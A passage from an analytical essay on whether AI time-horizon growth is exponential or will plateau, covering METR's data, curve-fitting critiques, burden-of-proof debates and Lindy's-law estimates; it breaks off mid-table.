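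That comparison makes the slowdown look easier to detect than it is. METR's interval is for the average doubling time over the whole period, whereas 164 days is the doubling time at the end. Averaged over the growth from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the same curve doubles every 137 days, well inside the interval. Its last point is only 20% below a pure exponential. In data of this quality, a technology with little more than two doublings left before a permanent limit would therefore look much like one with no limit.

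In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, John D. Cook (2026) took 16 random points from a simulated logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and its midpoint at time 0, added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. He planned to repeat this 1,000 times for each stretch of the curve.

| Times covered by the data | True level at the end | Fitted ceilings (true value: 1) |
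|---|---|---|
| −5 to −2 | 12% of the ceiling | The software found no solution |
| −5 to 0 | 50% | The software found no solution |
| −5 to 2 | 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| −5 to 3 | 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

Even with data up to 88% of the ceiling, some fits overestimated the ceiling by 70%. Using more data points narrowed the range of estimates for stretches of the curve where the software had already found solutions, but it still found none for the earlier stretches.

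Cook's errors of 0.05 are large for the earliest stretch, exceeding the curve's true value over about two thirds of it. METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, so its early points are more precise relative to their size than his. But a reader of Cook's post reran the earliest stretch with Bayesian methods and 10,000 points, which should have overcome much of the noise. The estimated growth rate was close to the true value, with a 90% interval of 0.91 to 1.01. The ceiling and midpoint remained poorly determined, because a higher ceiling with a later midpoint produces almost the same early curve.

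Sandberg and colleagues found that when software does fit a sigmoid to early data, it usually places the inflection point too close to the present and the ceiling too low, at around twice the current level. On a logistic curve these are the same error, because the inflection point comes at half the ceiling. In one of their simulated epidemics, the estimated turning point kept moving later as the forecast date did, until the real one arrived. They see the same pattern in the many premature forecasts of peak oil. They advise treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping is strong early on.

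Not knowing the ceiling affects forecasts of how high a curve will go more than forecasts of when it will bend. A ceiling 1,000 times higher delays the inflection point by only about ten doublings, because 2^10 is 1,024. That delay is 3.6 years at 131 days per doubling, or 2.4 years at 89 days, METR's figure for models since 2024.

Someone who expects horizons to top out at 100 hours and someone who expects them to reach 100,000 hours disagree by less than four years about when growth will start to slow. Sceptics can fairly point out that fast exponential growth soon reaches even a very high ceiling. But this does little to reassure anyone worried about what AI could do by the end of those years.

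### The inflection point of June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani claimed to have found the bend. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), had reported exponential growth with a doubling time of about seven months. According to Ge and colleagues, METR had also tried a sigmoid but set it aside because its inflection point lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

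Much of the disagreement probably comes from the loss function, the measure of misfit that a fitting program minimises. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error of the horizon itself. To see the difference, suppose a curve misses the horizon of each model below by 20%. The horizons come from METR's January 2026 table.

| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | Miss (minutes) | Share of total squared error, in minutes | Share, in logarithms |
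|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.007% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 12 | 2% | 20% |
| o3 | 121 | 24 | 9% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 43 | 28% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 64 | 62% | 20% |

When error is measured in minutes, the two newest models account for nearly 90% of it, and GPT-4 contributes very little. A curve can therefore miss the older models by a large factor and add almost no error, as long as it passes close to the last few. Ge and colleagues point out that progress from September 2024 onwards looks like a straight line on a linear scale. A sigmoid is nearly straight in its middle, so the fit places the inflection point in that period.

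Measuring misses in logarithms suits these data better than measuring them in minutes, because the errors are roughly proportional to the estimates. METR (2026) puts its margin at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models, which is a few minutes for GPT-4 and several hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Squared error in minutes gives the 64-minute miss about 8,000 times the weight of the 0.7-minute one, although both are equally small relative to METR's margins.

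Recent points may still deserve extra weight, because they contain whatever information the data have about damping. Sandberg and colleagues cite the forecaster Theodore Modis, who advises weighting them more heavily. But Modis also recommends trying several weightings and keeping the one that gives the highest ceiling, which would guard against the habit of placing the bend in the present.

### A model made of two sigmoids

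Ge and colleagues didn't rely on the curve alone. They also proposed a mechanism in which a model's horizon is a product of two technologies:

horizon = c × b(d) × (1 + g × r(d))

Here b is the capability of the base model, r is the contribution of reasoning, d is the release date, and c and g are constants. Both b and r follow logistic curves, and r counts only for reasoning models. On this account, larger models and more data raised base capability until further growth became too expensive, and reasoning training, which began with OpenAI's o1 models in late 2024, then kept the total rising. Fitted to METR's data, the model places the inflection point of the base curve in November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve in June 2026.

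A theorem in the paper shows how a series of such technologies can pass for steady exponential growth. It multiplies n logistic curves whose midpoints follow one another at equal distances, a:

f(x) = σ(x − a) × σ(x − 2a) × … × σ(x − na)

In this formula, x is time, σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and a is at least 2. At first, all n curves grow exponentially and their growth rates add up, so f grows like e^(nx). Each time a curve flattens, the total growth rate falls by about 1, so with four technologies it goes from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. Between the first and last midpoints, f is roughly exp(−(a/2)(n − x/a)²), whose growth rate at time x is n − x/a. After the last midpoint, f is always at least a quarter of its maximum.

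The theorem is correct, but its plateau follows directly from its assumptions. It assumes a fixed, finite number of technologies, each with a ceiling, so their product must have a ceiling too. The theorem also allows the growth rate only to fall, whereas the growth rate in METR's data rose in 2024. The fitted model allows such a rise because its "1 +" lets reasoning start from nothing and add its own growth, but the theorem omits the "1 +".

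Ge and colleagues forecast that growth will level off unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning comes along. They do not judge how likely such a breakthrough is. They name the technologies whose gains will run out and date the slowdown, as a specified bottleneck requires, but they infer the dates from the curve and do not measure how much more reasoning training can improve models.

In Ge and colleagues' comparison of fits, the scores depend heavily on the loss function. The plain sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, METR's exponential 340, and the two-part model 204. (If the units are squared minutes, as the sizes suggest, the sigmoid was typically off by 5 minutes and the exponential by 18.) But only the plain sigmoid had been fitted to minimise this error. A version of the two-part model with exponential components scored 2,875, over eight times worse than METR's simple exponential,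 even though it is more flexible. Ge and colleagues had fitted it to successes and failures on tasks rather than to the horizons in minutes. They concede that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every model on the data used to fit it.

They also call continued exponential growth plausible, accept that data alone cannot rule out either view, and describe their goal as showing "the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth". The version presented as a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still says that the paper makes no rigorous forecast, and adds a call for better ways to evaluate forecasts about AI.

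### Where later models fell

A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. Ge and colleagues found an inflection point between the releases of o3 (121 minutes) and GPT-5 (214 minutes), so their curve should level off between about four and seven hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in the month the paper appeared, was about 12 hours, and its lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) ranks the paper first in a mock hall of fame for people who saw a sigmoid too soon.

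The miss refutes that particular curve, but it doesn't show that a plateau is far off. METR's older trend was also too low. At seven months per doubling, GPT-5's 214 minutes would have grown to about 6.5 hours by February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 was well above that. The two-part model had stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so it was too low as well.

The two-part model predicted that growth would flatten after mid-2026, but METR's original tasks can't test this because of their 16-hour limit. In November 2026, METR found some capabilities still growing exponentially, which is evidence against an early plateau. However, it used a new set of tasks, so these measurements don't continue the original series.

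### Four curves through the same data

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) compared several curve shapes under the same statistical model, which removes the problem of mismatched loss functions. He used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together from a record of which students answered which questions correctly. Moss treated AI models as the students and METR's tasks as the questions. He assumed that a task's difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, but allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

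He then tried four ways in which ability might rise with a model's release date. A straight line corresponds to exponentially growing horizons. A quadratic curve accelerates, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve is an S-shape with a ceiling on ability. All four fitted METR's newer data about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about six points, too little to choose between them. These are the dates at which each curve reaches two levels of the 50% horizon, with 95% intervals:

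| Shape of ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

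Some forecasters treat a horizon of 125 years as the sign of a fully automated programmer. The dates when the three unbounded curves reach a one-month horizon span 10 months, and the dates when they reach 125 years span two and a half years. Each curve's interval is calculated as if that curve had the correct shape, so none of the intervals includes the largest uncertainty, which is whether the saturating curve is correct. Moss adds that the intervals are also too narrow because he treated METR's human times as exact.

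The power law Moss fitted could have bent downwards, but it showed no sign of slower-than-exponential growth. A curve with a ceiling fitted just as well, which is possible because most of its slowdown can still lie ahead. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The data hardly changed his initial assumption about that date, so they were no more informative about an explosion than about a ceiling.

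A METR researcher replied that Moss had left out models that predate the newer data set, going back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole range best. When Moss refitted the curves to all the data, their scores came even closer, to within about three points of each other. The old models add a well-known kink to the trend, which no single smooth curve fits well.

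In a second exchange, Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too high because METR ignored differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length. METR staff answered that METR's curve includes every task near a given length, easy or hard, so it already reflects some of that spread. Moss withdrew his description of METR's method, but the estimates still differed. For the newest model in the comparison, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes and Moss estimated about 5.

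A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's figures were low because Moss had pooled tasks that people had completed with tasks for which METR had only a rough estimate of the time. He recalled hearing that, among tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measurement.

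These disagreements about the level affect the dates less than the choice of curve does. In Moss's tables, switching to his lower 80% horizons delays the crossings by 10 to 20 months, while switching to the saturating curve removes them altogether.

The data are more useful for detecting changes of pace that have already happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several candidate curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The same method could confirm a slowdown once enough models had come out after it, but how well a curve predicts data from before the bend is little evidence of where the bend will be.

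### Whether growth is exponential depends on the scale

So far the measure of progress has been the time horizon in minutes. METR's method for estimating it assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate the relation between time and difficulty with a flexible curve that doesn't require this assumption.

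The assumption held fairly well over most of the range, but it failed between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Their method scored better on average than METR's on all twelve of their measures of prediction on new tasks. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual models, the margin of error was too wide to show a difference. The finding is therefore stronger evidence about how to read the chart around 2023 than about the latest models.

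METR's tasks go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation between time and difficulty should stay the same for longer tasks. Suppose that AI ability keeps rising at a constant rate. The trend in time horizons will seem to speed up sharply if difficulty hardly increases between, say, 50 and 500 hours, and to stall if difficulty rises steeply there. Neither bend would come from a change in the pace of AI research.

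Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their estimates don't use release dates, so the exponential pattern doesn't come from the statistical model. They also calculated each model's ability directly, on a scale where one extra unit multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's chart almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be an exact match). The rescaling turns equal steps in ability into equal multiples of time, so the same test results show exponential growth when measured in minutes and roughly linear growth when measured in ability.

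Neither minutes nor doublings are the natural scale. Measured in minutes, the increase from Claude Opus 4.5 (320) to Claude Opus 4.6 (about 720) was larger than all earlier progress combined. Measured in doublings, it was 1.2, compared with 6.5 from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. Few people would say that one model update outweighed all previous progress in AI, which is a reason not to equate minutes with capability. An employer who pays for work by the hour might still find minutes more useful. Epoch's index isn't a neutral alternative, because its units depend on the statistical model that combines the benchmarks.

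Whether a trend has an inflection point can depend on the unit of measurement, which weakens some arguments on both sides. A logistic curve in minutes has an inflection point, but the logarithm of the same curve has none, because its growth slows from beginning to end. So even if the fit had been perfect, the claim that AI passed its inflection point in June 2025 would be true or false only relative to a unit. Similarly, "exponential" describes progress measured in human time, and doesn't by itself imply that AI research is speeding up or must soon reach a limit.

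The date when models reach a given level does not depend on the chart's scale. If no model ever completes half of a fixed set of month-long tasks, that is true whether the chart shows minutes, doublings or odds. Forecasters and sceptics can therefore make their claims comparable by stating a level and a date.

### Evidence from outside the curve

Early data alone cannot show whether a trend will continue or plateau. An excellent exponential fit doesn't prove that there is no ceiling ahead, because a curve already at 20% of its ceiling would fit the data nearly as well. A fitted inflection point isn't proof of a plateau either, since fits to early data tend to place one near the present whether or not it is there. Agreement between several curves doesn't help, because they may all match the past and diverge immediately afterwards.

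Sandberg and colleagues mainly recommend learning about the process behind the curve. To illustrate this, they simulated estimating the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points before its inflection. Across 500 trials, the average estimate was 0.88 when they didn't know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did, against a true value of 1. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because they had assumed beforehand that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value. The growth rate is also what forecasters least need help with, because they can estimate it from early data.

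Knowing the ceiling itself helps far more. For a disease, the ceiling is the size of the population. In a simple model where people mix at random and each case at first infects R others, immunity stops new infections from rising once a share 1 − 1/R of the population has had the disease, which is two thirds if R is 3. Epidemiologists can estimate R before the curve bends by tracing contacts or studying similar diseases, although the estimate for a new disease is least certain early in an outbreak, when they need it most. To predict when AI progress will slow, a forecaster needs similar estimates of how much of some input remains, how fast developers are using it up, and how heavily progress depends on it.

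## Who has to name a mechanism

Estimates of how much of an input remains are hard to get, so the two sides often argue about who should supply them, each saying that the burden of proof lies with the other. In court, the party with the burden loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Forecasting has no such rule, so anyone who wants to apply one has to argue for it.

### The size of the dish

The simplest argument that AI will not reach the level that worries people is that nothing grows exponentially forever. This argument also needs the premise that growth will slow before AI reaches that level, as the earlier comparison of ceilings showed.

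Bacteria in a laboratory dish, the textbook case of exponential growth, show what someone needs to know to supply this premise. Suppose one cell lands in a dish with enough food for a billion, and the cells double every 20 minutes. Growth will stop after about 30 doublings, or ten hours. If a million cells are enough to make someone ill, the dish reaches that number after 6 hours and 40 minutes, with 99.9% of the food still there. A prediction that growth would eventually end would be correct, but it would not rule out reaching a million cells. To rule that out, a biologist would have to know that the dish is very small, which she can find out by measuring it before the first cell divides.

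*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay from about 2023 by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, starts from the same bacteria example and supplies the missing premise. The author grants that a limit reached only after AI has used up the universe would come too late to help anyone, but places the limit within a factor of ten of the level of human knowledge. The author argues that models learn from what people have written, and once they have absorbed it, they must discover new things by experiment, which takes time however clever the experimenter is.

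This is an argument about where the ceiling is, and people can dispute it on its merits. One commenter replied that human brains are probably far from the limits of intelligence, because neurons fire only 1 to 100 times a second, while computers run much faster and their size isn't limited by the birth canal.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi debates a similar point with Abram, who by Tsvi's account gives about even odds that AI will be improving itself without limit by 2029. Abram says it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Tsvi answers that it would be no coincidence, because nearly all the training data come from humans. Abram accepts that this defeats his argument as he first put it. The discussion has by then moved from exponentials to training data, and an argument for a ceiling at the human level does have to come from facts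 of that kind.

### Alexander's dilemma

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander puts the burden on anyone who claims that AI capabilities will never reach some frightening level. If they are modelling the process, he wants to see the model. He asks whether they have worked out how fast data centres will grow and algorithms improve, and whether they know the existing models of AI progress and can say where those go wrong. If they are instead treating AI as a black box, and so claim no knowledge of what drives it, he thinks they should accept the default for processes that nobody understands. His default is Lindy's law, under which such a process lasts, on average, about as long again as it already has. Neither approach leads to a confident prediction that the trend will stop soon.

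In posing the dilemma, Alexander accepts that exponentials end and asks the sceptic for the missing mechanism. The dilemma's weakness is its assumption that people either have a model or know nothing. Nearly everyone is somewhere in between, including the forecasters Alexander defends. By his own account, they know how data centres work and how much data centres cost, but they are unsure how long researchers will keep finding ways around data shortages, and they don't know why scaling laws hold or whether they will continue to hold.

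Even partial knowledge of a process can help predict when a trend will slow. Suppose that spending on AI training stands at 0.1% of the world's economic output and triples every year. It would exceed world output within seven years, so its growth must slow before then. Someone who has done this calculation knows something about the process and has no reason to accept a default forecast that ignores it. But the calculation gives only a latest date for one driver to slow, and leaves open how much capabilities would slow as a result. Alexander can reasonably ask the sceptic to show this partial model and say how much of the conclusion rests on it. He would probably be content with that, since he also writes that understanding the process is the best way to predict how long a trend will last.

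The same dilemma applies to people who extend the trend. Someone who has no model but says that time horizons will reach a month in 2028 is claiming more than they can justify by treating the trend as a black box. Lindy's law gives a typical duration with a wide spread, and Alexander's own version gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

### When one shortage is enough

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* also makes an argument that puts the burden of naming a mechanism on the other side. It lists five limits on AI: computing power, algorithms, data, the pace of scientific discovery, and the unpredictability of the world.

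1. Exponential growth continues only while none of its limits binds.
2. Any one of them is enough to end it.
3. There are at least five.
4. Predicting continued growth is therefore a much stronger claim than predicting a slowdown.

A sceptic can argue that the trend may not continue without saying which of the five limits will bind. If each limit has an independent 90% chance of not binding before some date, the chance that none binds is 59%. At 80% each, it is 33%.

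However, the claim that any one limit is enough depends on how the inputs combine. Car production, for example, needs one engine and one body per car, so output equals whichever of the two is scarcer. If the supply of engines stops growing, so does the number of cars. But suppose that output follows a different rule:

output = √(A × B)

If inputs A and B each double every four months, output does too. If A then stops growing, output still doubles, but every eight months. Under this rule, a shortage lengthens the doubling time but doesn't end exponential growth, because growth in B partly makes up for the missing A.

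Which rule is closer to the truth depends partly on how much time people have. A company can rarely replace one input with another within a few months, but over several years it can often redesign the process to need less of whatever is scarce. Abram gives the example of language models, where developers got past a real limit by changing what the models learned from. A model that learns only by imitating text can at best do what people can write down in large quantities. Training on human ratings raised that limit to people's ability to recognise a good answer. Reasoning training raised it again, because for some tasks a program can grade the answer without human judgement.

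The five chances are not independent either, because a company can move money and researchers to whichever input is holding it back. Commenters on the essay suggested that a company short of data could work on algorithms that need less of it. They argued that such algorithms must be possible because people learn from far less data than language models do.

The essay's author agreed that algorithms were the weakest of the five limits, but gave two reasons for doubt. The first is that researchers had used one family of neural networks since the 1980s, even though slow hardware gave them every incentive to find something better. This isn't convincing, because they did find better designs in that time, including the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The second reason is stronger. Evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance, in which case people need more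 data than they seem to.

Substitution also takes time, and somebody has to find the substitute. In the debate between Tsvi and Abram, an audience member compared Abram's answers to whack-a-mole. Abram could deal with every obstacle that someone named, the audience member argued, but anyone who expects superintelligence soon should have a reason to think there are no unnamed ones. Abram replied that researchers who fail can try again. That is a good reason to expect them to succeed eventually, but a weaker reason to expect success by 2029, since every retry takes time. He added that AI systems don't need to overcome every obstacle themselves, only to become good enough at AI research to speed up the search. In that case, the date depends on far fewer abilities.

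### Causes that nobody has listed

A list of obstacles can mislead even if every item on it is correct. In *All of Lizka's Comments + Replies*, Lizka describes a pattern she has seen repeatedly. Some people point to a rising curve, and others answer that whatever drives it has a limit. The sceptics turn out to be right about the limit. For example, chips have no room for more transistors, or companies run low on good training data. Then something new replaces the old driver, and the quantity people cared about keeps rising. She concludes that the success of people who said only "the curve is going up" is not luck.

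1. The drivers that people can name are usually only part of what makes a curve rise. Behind them there is often a broader force, such as the rewards for whoever makes the next advance.
2. People can see the limits of a known driver, but its replacement may not exist yet.
3. Forecasts that add up the known drivers therefore tend to expect a slowdown too early.
4. So forecasters should give some weight to the curve simply continuing.

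Lizka doesn't claim that progress will stay exactly exponential, and she agrees that nobody should extend a baby's growth curve to age ten.

A commenter called titotal asked why each new development should arrive at just the right moment. A series of S-curves has flat stretches, and Lizka's pattern leaves their length unspecified. AI has had such stretches before, in the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1990s, when funding and interest collapsed. Someone replied that the winters are hard to see in a graph of computer chess performance. That is a fair reply for chess, but chess programs improved partly because computers kept getting faster through the winters, and faster computers didn't help capabilities that needed a new idea.

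Eli Rose asked which trends the rule has worked well for, and how well. As a counterexample, he mentioned Spain, where anyone extrapolating economic growth in 2009 might have been badly wrong about the next ten years. The example counts against following a curve blindly, but less against giving it some weight. The financial crisis was under way by 2009, so forecasters had a specific reason to expect a break in the trend.

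World population, which came up in the same discussion, is a harder case for Lizka's argument. It grew exponentially for centuries, but the growth rate peaked about 60 years ago, and since then the world has added roughly a billion people every twelve years. That increase was about 2.1% a year when there were four billion people and is about 1% now that there are eight billion, and nothing has restored the earlier rate. The trend's best-known critics expected famine to end it, but it ended because people had fewer children. Causes that nobody has listed can therefore end a trend as well as prolong it, and Lizka's argument covers only the ones that prolong it.

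Her pattern can also make a forecast impossible to disprove. If the quantity that counts is "what people really cared about", a forecaster can switch from transistors per chip to calculations per dollar when the first curve flattens, and to another quantity when the second does. To test the rule fairly, forecasters have to choose the quantity in advance.

### Asking the same of people who extend the line

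Tsvi has tried to find out how people become confident that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, will arrive within a few years. His charitable reconstruction of their reasoning follows.

1. AI systems now do many tasks that they recently couldn't do.
2. They may still do much worse on tasks that need truly new ideas.
3. The range of tasks has kept growing, so current research will soon produce systems that can do those as well.

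This argument also relies on an unstated premise, that originality grew along with the range of tasks. Tsvi asks what justifies this induction. He thinks models mostly copy ideas that people already had, so success at familiar work is weak evidence that they can come up with their own. Abram's best answer is a mechanism. He points out that AI companies twice changed their training methods when the old ones were reaching their limits, and he expects them to do so again.

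The 2025 essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that METR's trend needs similar support. METR had suggested that AI might need a time horizon of tens of hours to automate much of AI research, and of a month to cause a catastrophe. The essay gives reasons to doubt that hours measure the same thing from one task to the next. For example, Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to cross the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard.

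The essay also objects that AI companies can train models directly on problems with checkable answers, like METR's, and that these tend to be easier than problems where nobody knows what a solution would look like. Scores may therefore improve faster than the abilities people want to forecast. The essay compares this to predicting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. Canoes were bound to come before spaceships, but nobody could have used the date of the first canoe to predict when a spaceship would follow.

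One commenter defended METR's trend as an empirical regularity, which can be useful without a theory behind it. Models that predict text better also do better at many other tasks, though nobody can derive from first principles why they should. METR had also found that horizons grew at similar rates on tidy and messier tasks.

A critic answered that even the messier tasks were software tasks with checkable results. The critic estimated that METR's later work on other fields should raise the odds from 1:1 to perhaps 2:1 that time horizons are a useful measure across fields, but thought it provided almost no evidence about when AI would be able to do the things people fear.

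The critic's estimate seems about right. Engineers can treat a spring's pull as proportional to its stretch without a theory of metal, but they know roughly where the rule fails because people have stretched springs until they broke. Nobody has such experience with AI, so an unexplained regularity supports extending the same measurement a little further but gives much less support to a claim about a different ability. METR's mixed results from November 2026 fit both points.

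### Russell's chicken and Moore's law

Bertrand Russell described a case in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) that seems to favour sceptics. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life, and the trend has no exceptions until the day he wrings its neck instead.

The chicken would get daily meals whether the man was fond of it or was fattening it for dinner, so even a thousand meals are no evidence for one explanation over the other. But a sceptical chicken that announced every morning that it would be killed that day would have been wrong every morning except the last. Both chickens would have done better with information from outside their own records, such as the age at which older chickens had disappeared from the yard.

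Moore's law shows how this kind of information can shift the burden of naming a mechanism. In 1995 the newest chips had features about 350 nanometres wide, while neighbouring atoms in silicon are about a quarter of a nanometre apart. Halving the width of a transistor fits four times as many into the same area, which is two doublings. Features could halve about 10.5 times before reaching the width of a single atom. That is 21 doublings, or 42 years at two years per doubling. The physics known in 1995 therefore put the outer limit in the late 2030s and was no reason to expect a stop before 2000. Anyone who predicted one had to name some other obstacle and explain why engineers wouldn't get around it.

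Now suppose that the curve has the same slope but features are ten atoms wide. Fewer than seven doublings remain even if a transistor could shrink to one atom, so the trend has at most 13 years left. Anyone who expects it to last another twenty has to explain how.

The limit applies to the size of transistors, not to everything people want to infer from it. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* imagines a dialogue with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who forecasts AI from the growth of computing power. He has considered the arguments that Moore's law will break down and found them unconvincing, for reasons his book explains over several chapters. He has therefore done what sceptics ask of people who extend Moore's law. But his forecast also assumes that AI will arrive once computers reach a certain power, and evidence about chips can't establish that.

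### Confidence in either direction needs evidence

Courts have a burden of proof because they must reach a verdict. Forecasters can give probabilities instead, and then Bayes' rule sets out what each side needs:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way, such as the chicken's meals, has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability of the claim.

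Suppose someone starts out unsure when the growth of time horizons will slow sharply, and gives a 20% chance to a slowdown before 2028, 25% to 2028–2031, 25% to 2032–2039, and 30% to 2040 or later. The table shows how strong the evidence would have to be for them to make various confident claims.

| Claim | Starting probability | Probability claimed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth slows before 2028 | 20% | 80% | 16 |
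| Growth slows in 2028–2031 | 25% | 80% | 12 |
| Growth keeps its pace through 2031 | 55% | 90% | 7.4 |
| Growth keeps its pace through 2039 | 30% | 80% | 9.3 |

The starting figures are invented, and different figures would give different ratios. But from any broad starting point, a confident prediction of either a slowdown or continued growth needs strong evidence. A good exponential fit to past data is very weak evidence, since curves with and without a ceiling fitted METR's data about equally well. A count of the remaining training data or a list of the data centres under construction could be much stronger evidence, because either finding would be much more likely under one view than the other.

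Forecasts of AGI work the same way. Suppose that in 2016 someone gave a 5% chance to AGI by 2026, 15% to 2026–2031, and 80% to later dates. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the odds of arrival by 2031 become 15 to 80. If this person now puts the chance at 60%, the odds have risen to 3 to 2, so the evidence from those ten years must have had a likelihood ratio of 8.

Whether it did is the main point in dispute between people like Abram and people like Tsvi. Both have seen AI systems learn to write programs and solve hard mathematics problems. If these feats would be very unlikely in a world where AGI is still decades away, a ratio of 8 is easy to justify. Tsvi thinks they would be fairly likely in such a world, because models can do a lot with what they have learned from people. Asking each side how likely the feats would be in that world would probably be more useful than asking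 who has the burden of proof.

People can also disagree about which assumption to start from. Gregory Lewis, whom Lizka quotes with approval, guesses that the right starting assumption slightly favours an early bend in the trend. He thinks what people know about the mechanism usually outweighs that assumption, but he isn't sure it does for AI.

How much evidence a claim needs in practice depends on what people want to do with it. Suppose a safety rule is worth adopting if there is at least a 10% chance of dangerous AI by 2030. Its supporters can then be very unsure about the trend, while its opponents have to be over 90% confident that dangerous AI won't arrive by that date. If a measure is so burdensome that it makes sense only when the chance is at least 80%, its supporters are the ones who need to be confident.

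Tsvi complains that people working to reduce catastrophic risks put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. A participant in the discussion of *broad timelines* worries less about this, because they expect work aimed at early AGI to remain fairly useful if AGI comes late, and work aimed at late AGI to be less useful if AGI comes early. If that is right, people can sensibly prepare for early AGI without being confident that it is coming.

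## What to expect when the mechanism is unknown

People may have to estimate the probability that a trend will continue without knowing what drives it. Scott Alexander's default in such cases is Lindy's law, the expectation that a process of unknown nature will last about as long again as it already has. The law is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians reckoned that a show that had run for two weeks would run for two more.

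### Gott's derivation

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived a precise version of the rule by assuming that he was not observing something at a special time. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old, and wondered how long it would stand. Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning* that he knew little about East-West relations but saw nothing special about the timing of his visit. He therefore reasoned that there was a 50% chance he was seeing the wall in the middle half of its life. If he was at the start of that half, the wall would stand for another three times its current age, and if he was at the end, for another third of it. He told a friend that the wall had a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years later, within that range.

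Gott (1993) turned this reasoning into a general formula in the journal *Nature*. Suppose a process has lasted t years so far and will last T years in total.

1. If the present is a random moment in the process, the share of its life that is already over, t/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.
2. The process ends within s more years if T is less than t + s, which means that t/T is greater than t/(t + s).
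3. The chance of that is 1 − t/(t + s), or s/(t + s).

When s equals t, the chance is 1/2, so the median remaining life equals the present age. Gott usually gives a 95% range, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it.

### Where the 22% comes from

Alexander counts the "scaling era", in which developers have improved models largely by making them bigger, from 2019. That made it seven years old when he wrote. The chance that the trend ends within two more years is then 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. Other periods follow from the same formula:

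| Further years | Chance that the trend has ended |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 21 | 75% |
| 63 | 90% |

Alexander writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but seven is the median. The mean is infinite because the formula gives small probabilities to very long durations. The first hundred years from now contribute 19 years to the mean, the first thousand 35, and the first million 83, and the total grows without limit.

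A mean remaining life equal to the present age requires a different distribution from Gott's. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long alien technologies might stay detectable, defines the law by the mean and shows that the probability of a total duration T must then fall faster than 1/T², which is exactly the rate in Gott's formula. If the mean remaining life equals the age, the probability falls as 1/T³, and the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. That is nearly twice the chance under Gott's formula, although both distributions fit the phrase "about as long again".

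The start date matters even more.

| Start of the count | Age when Alexander wrote (years) | Chance of an end or change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, when AI became a research field | 70 | 3% |
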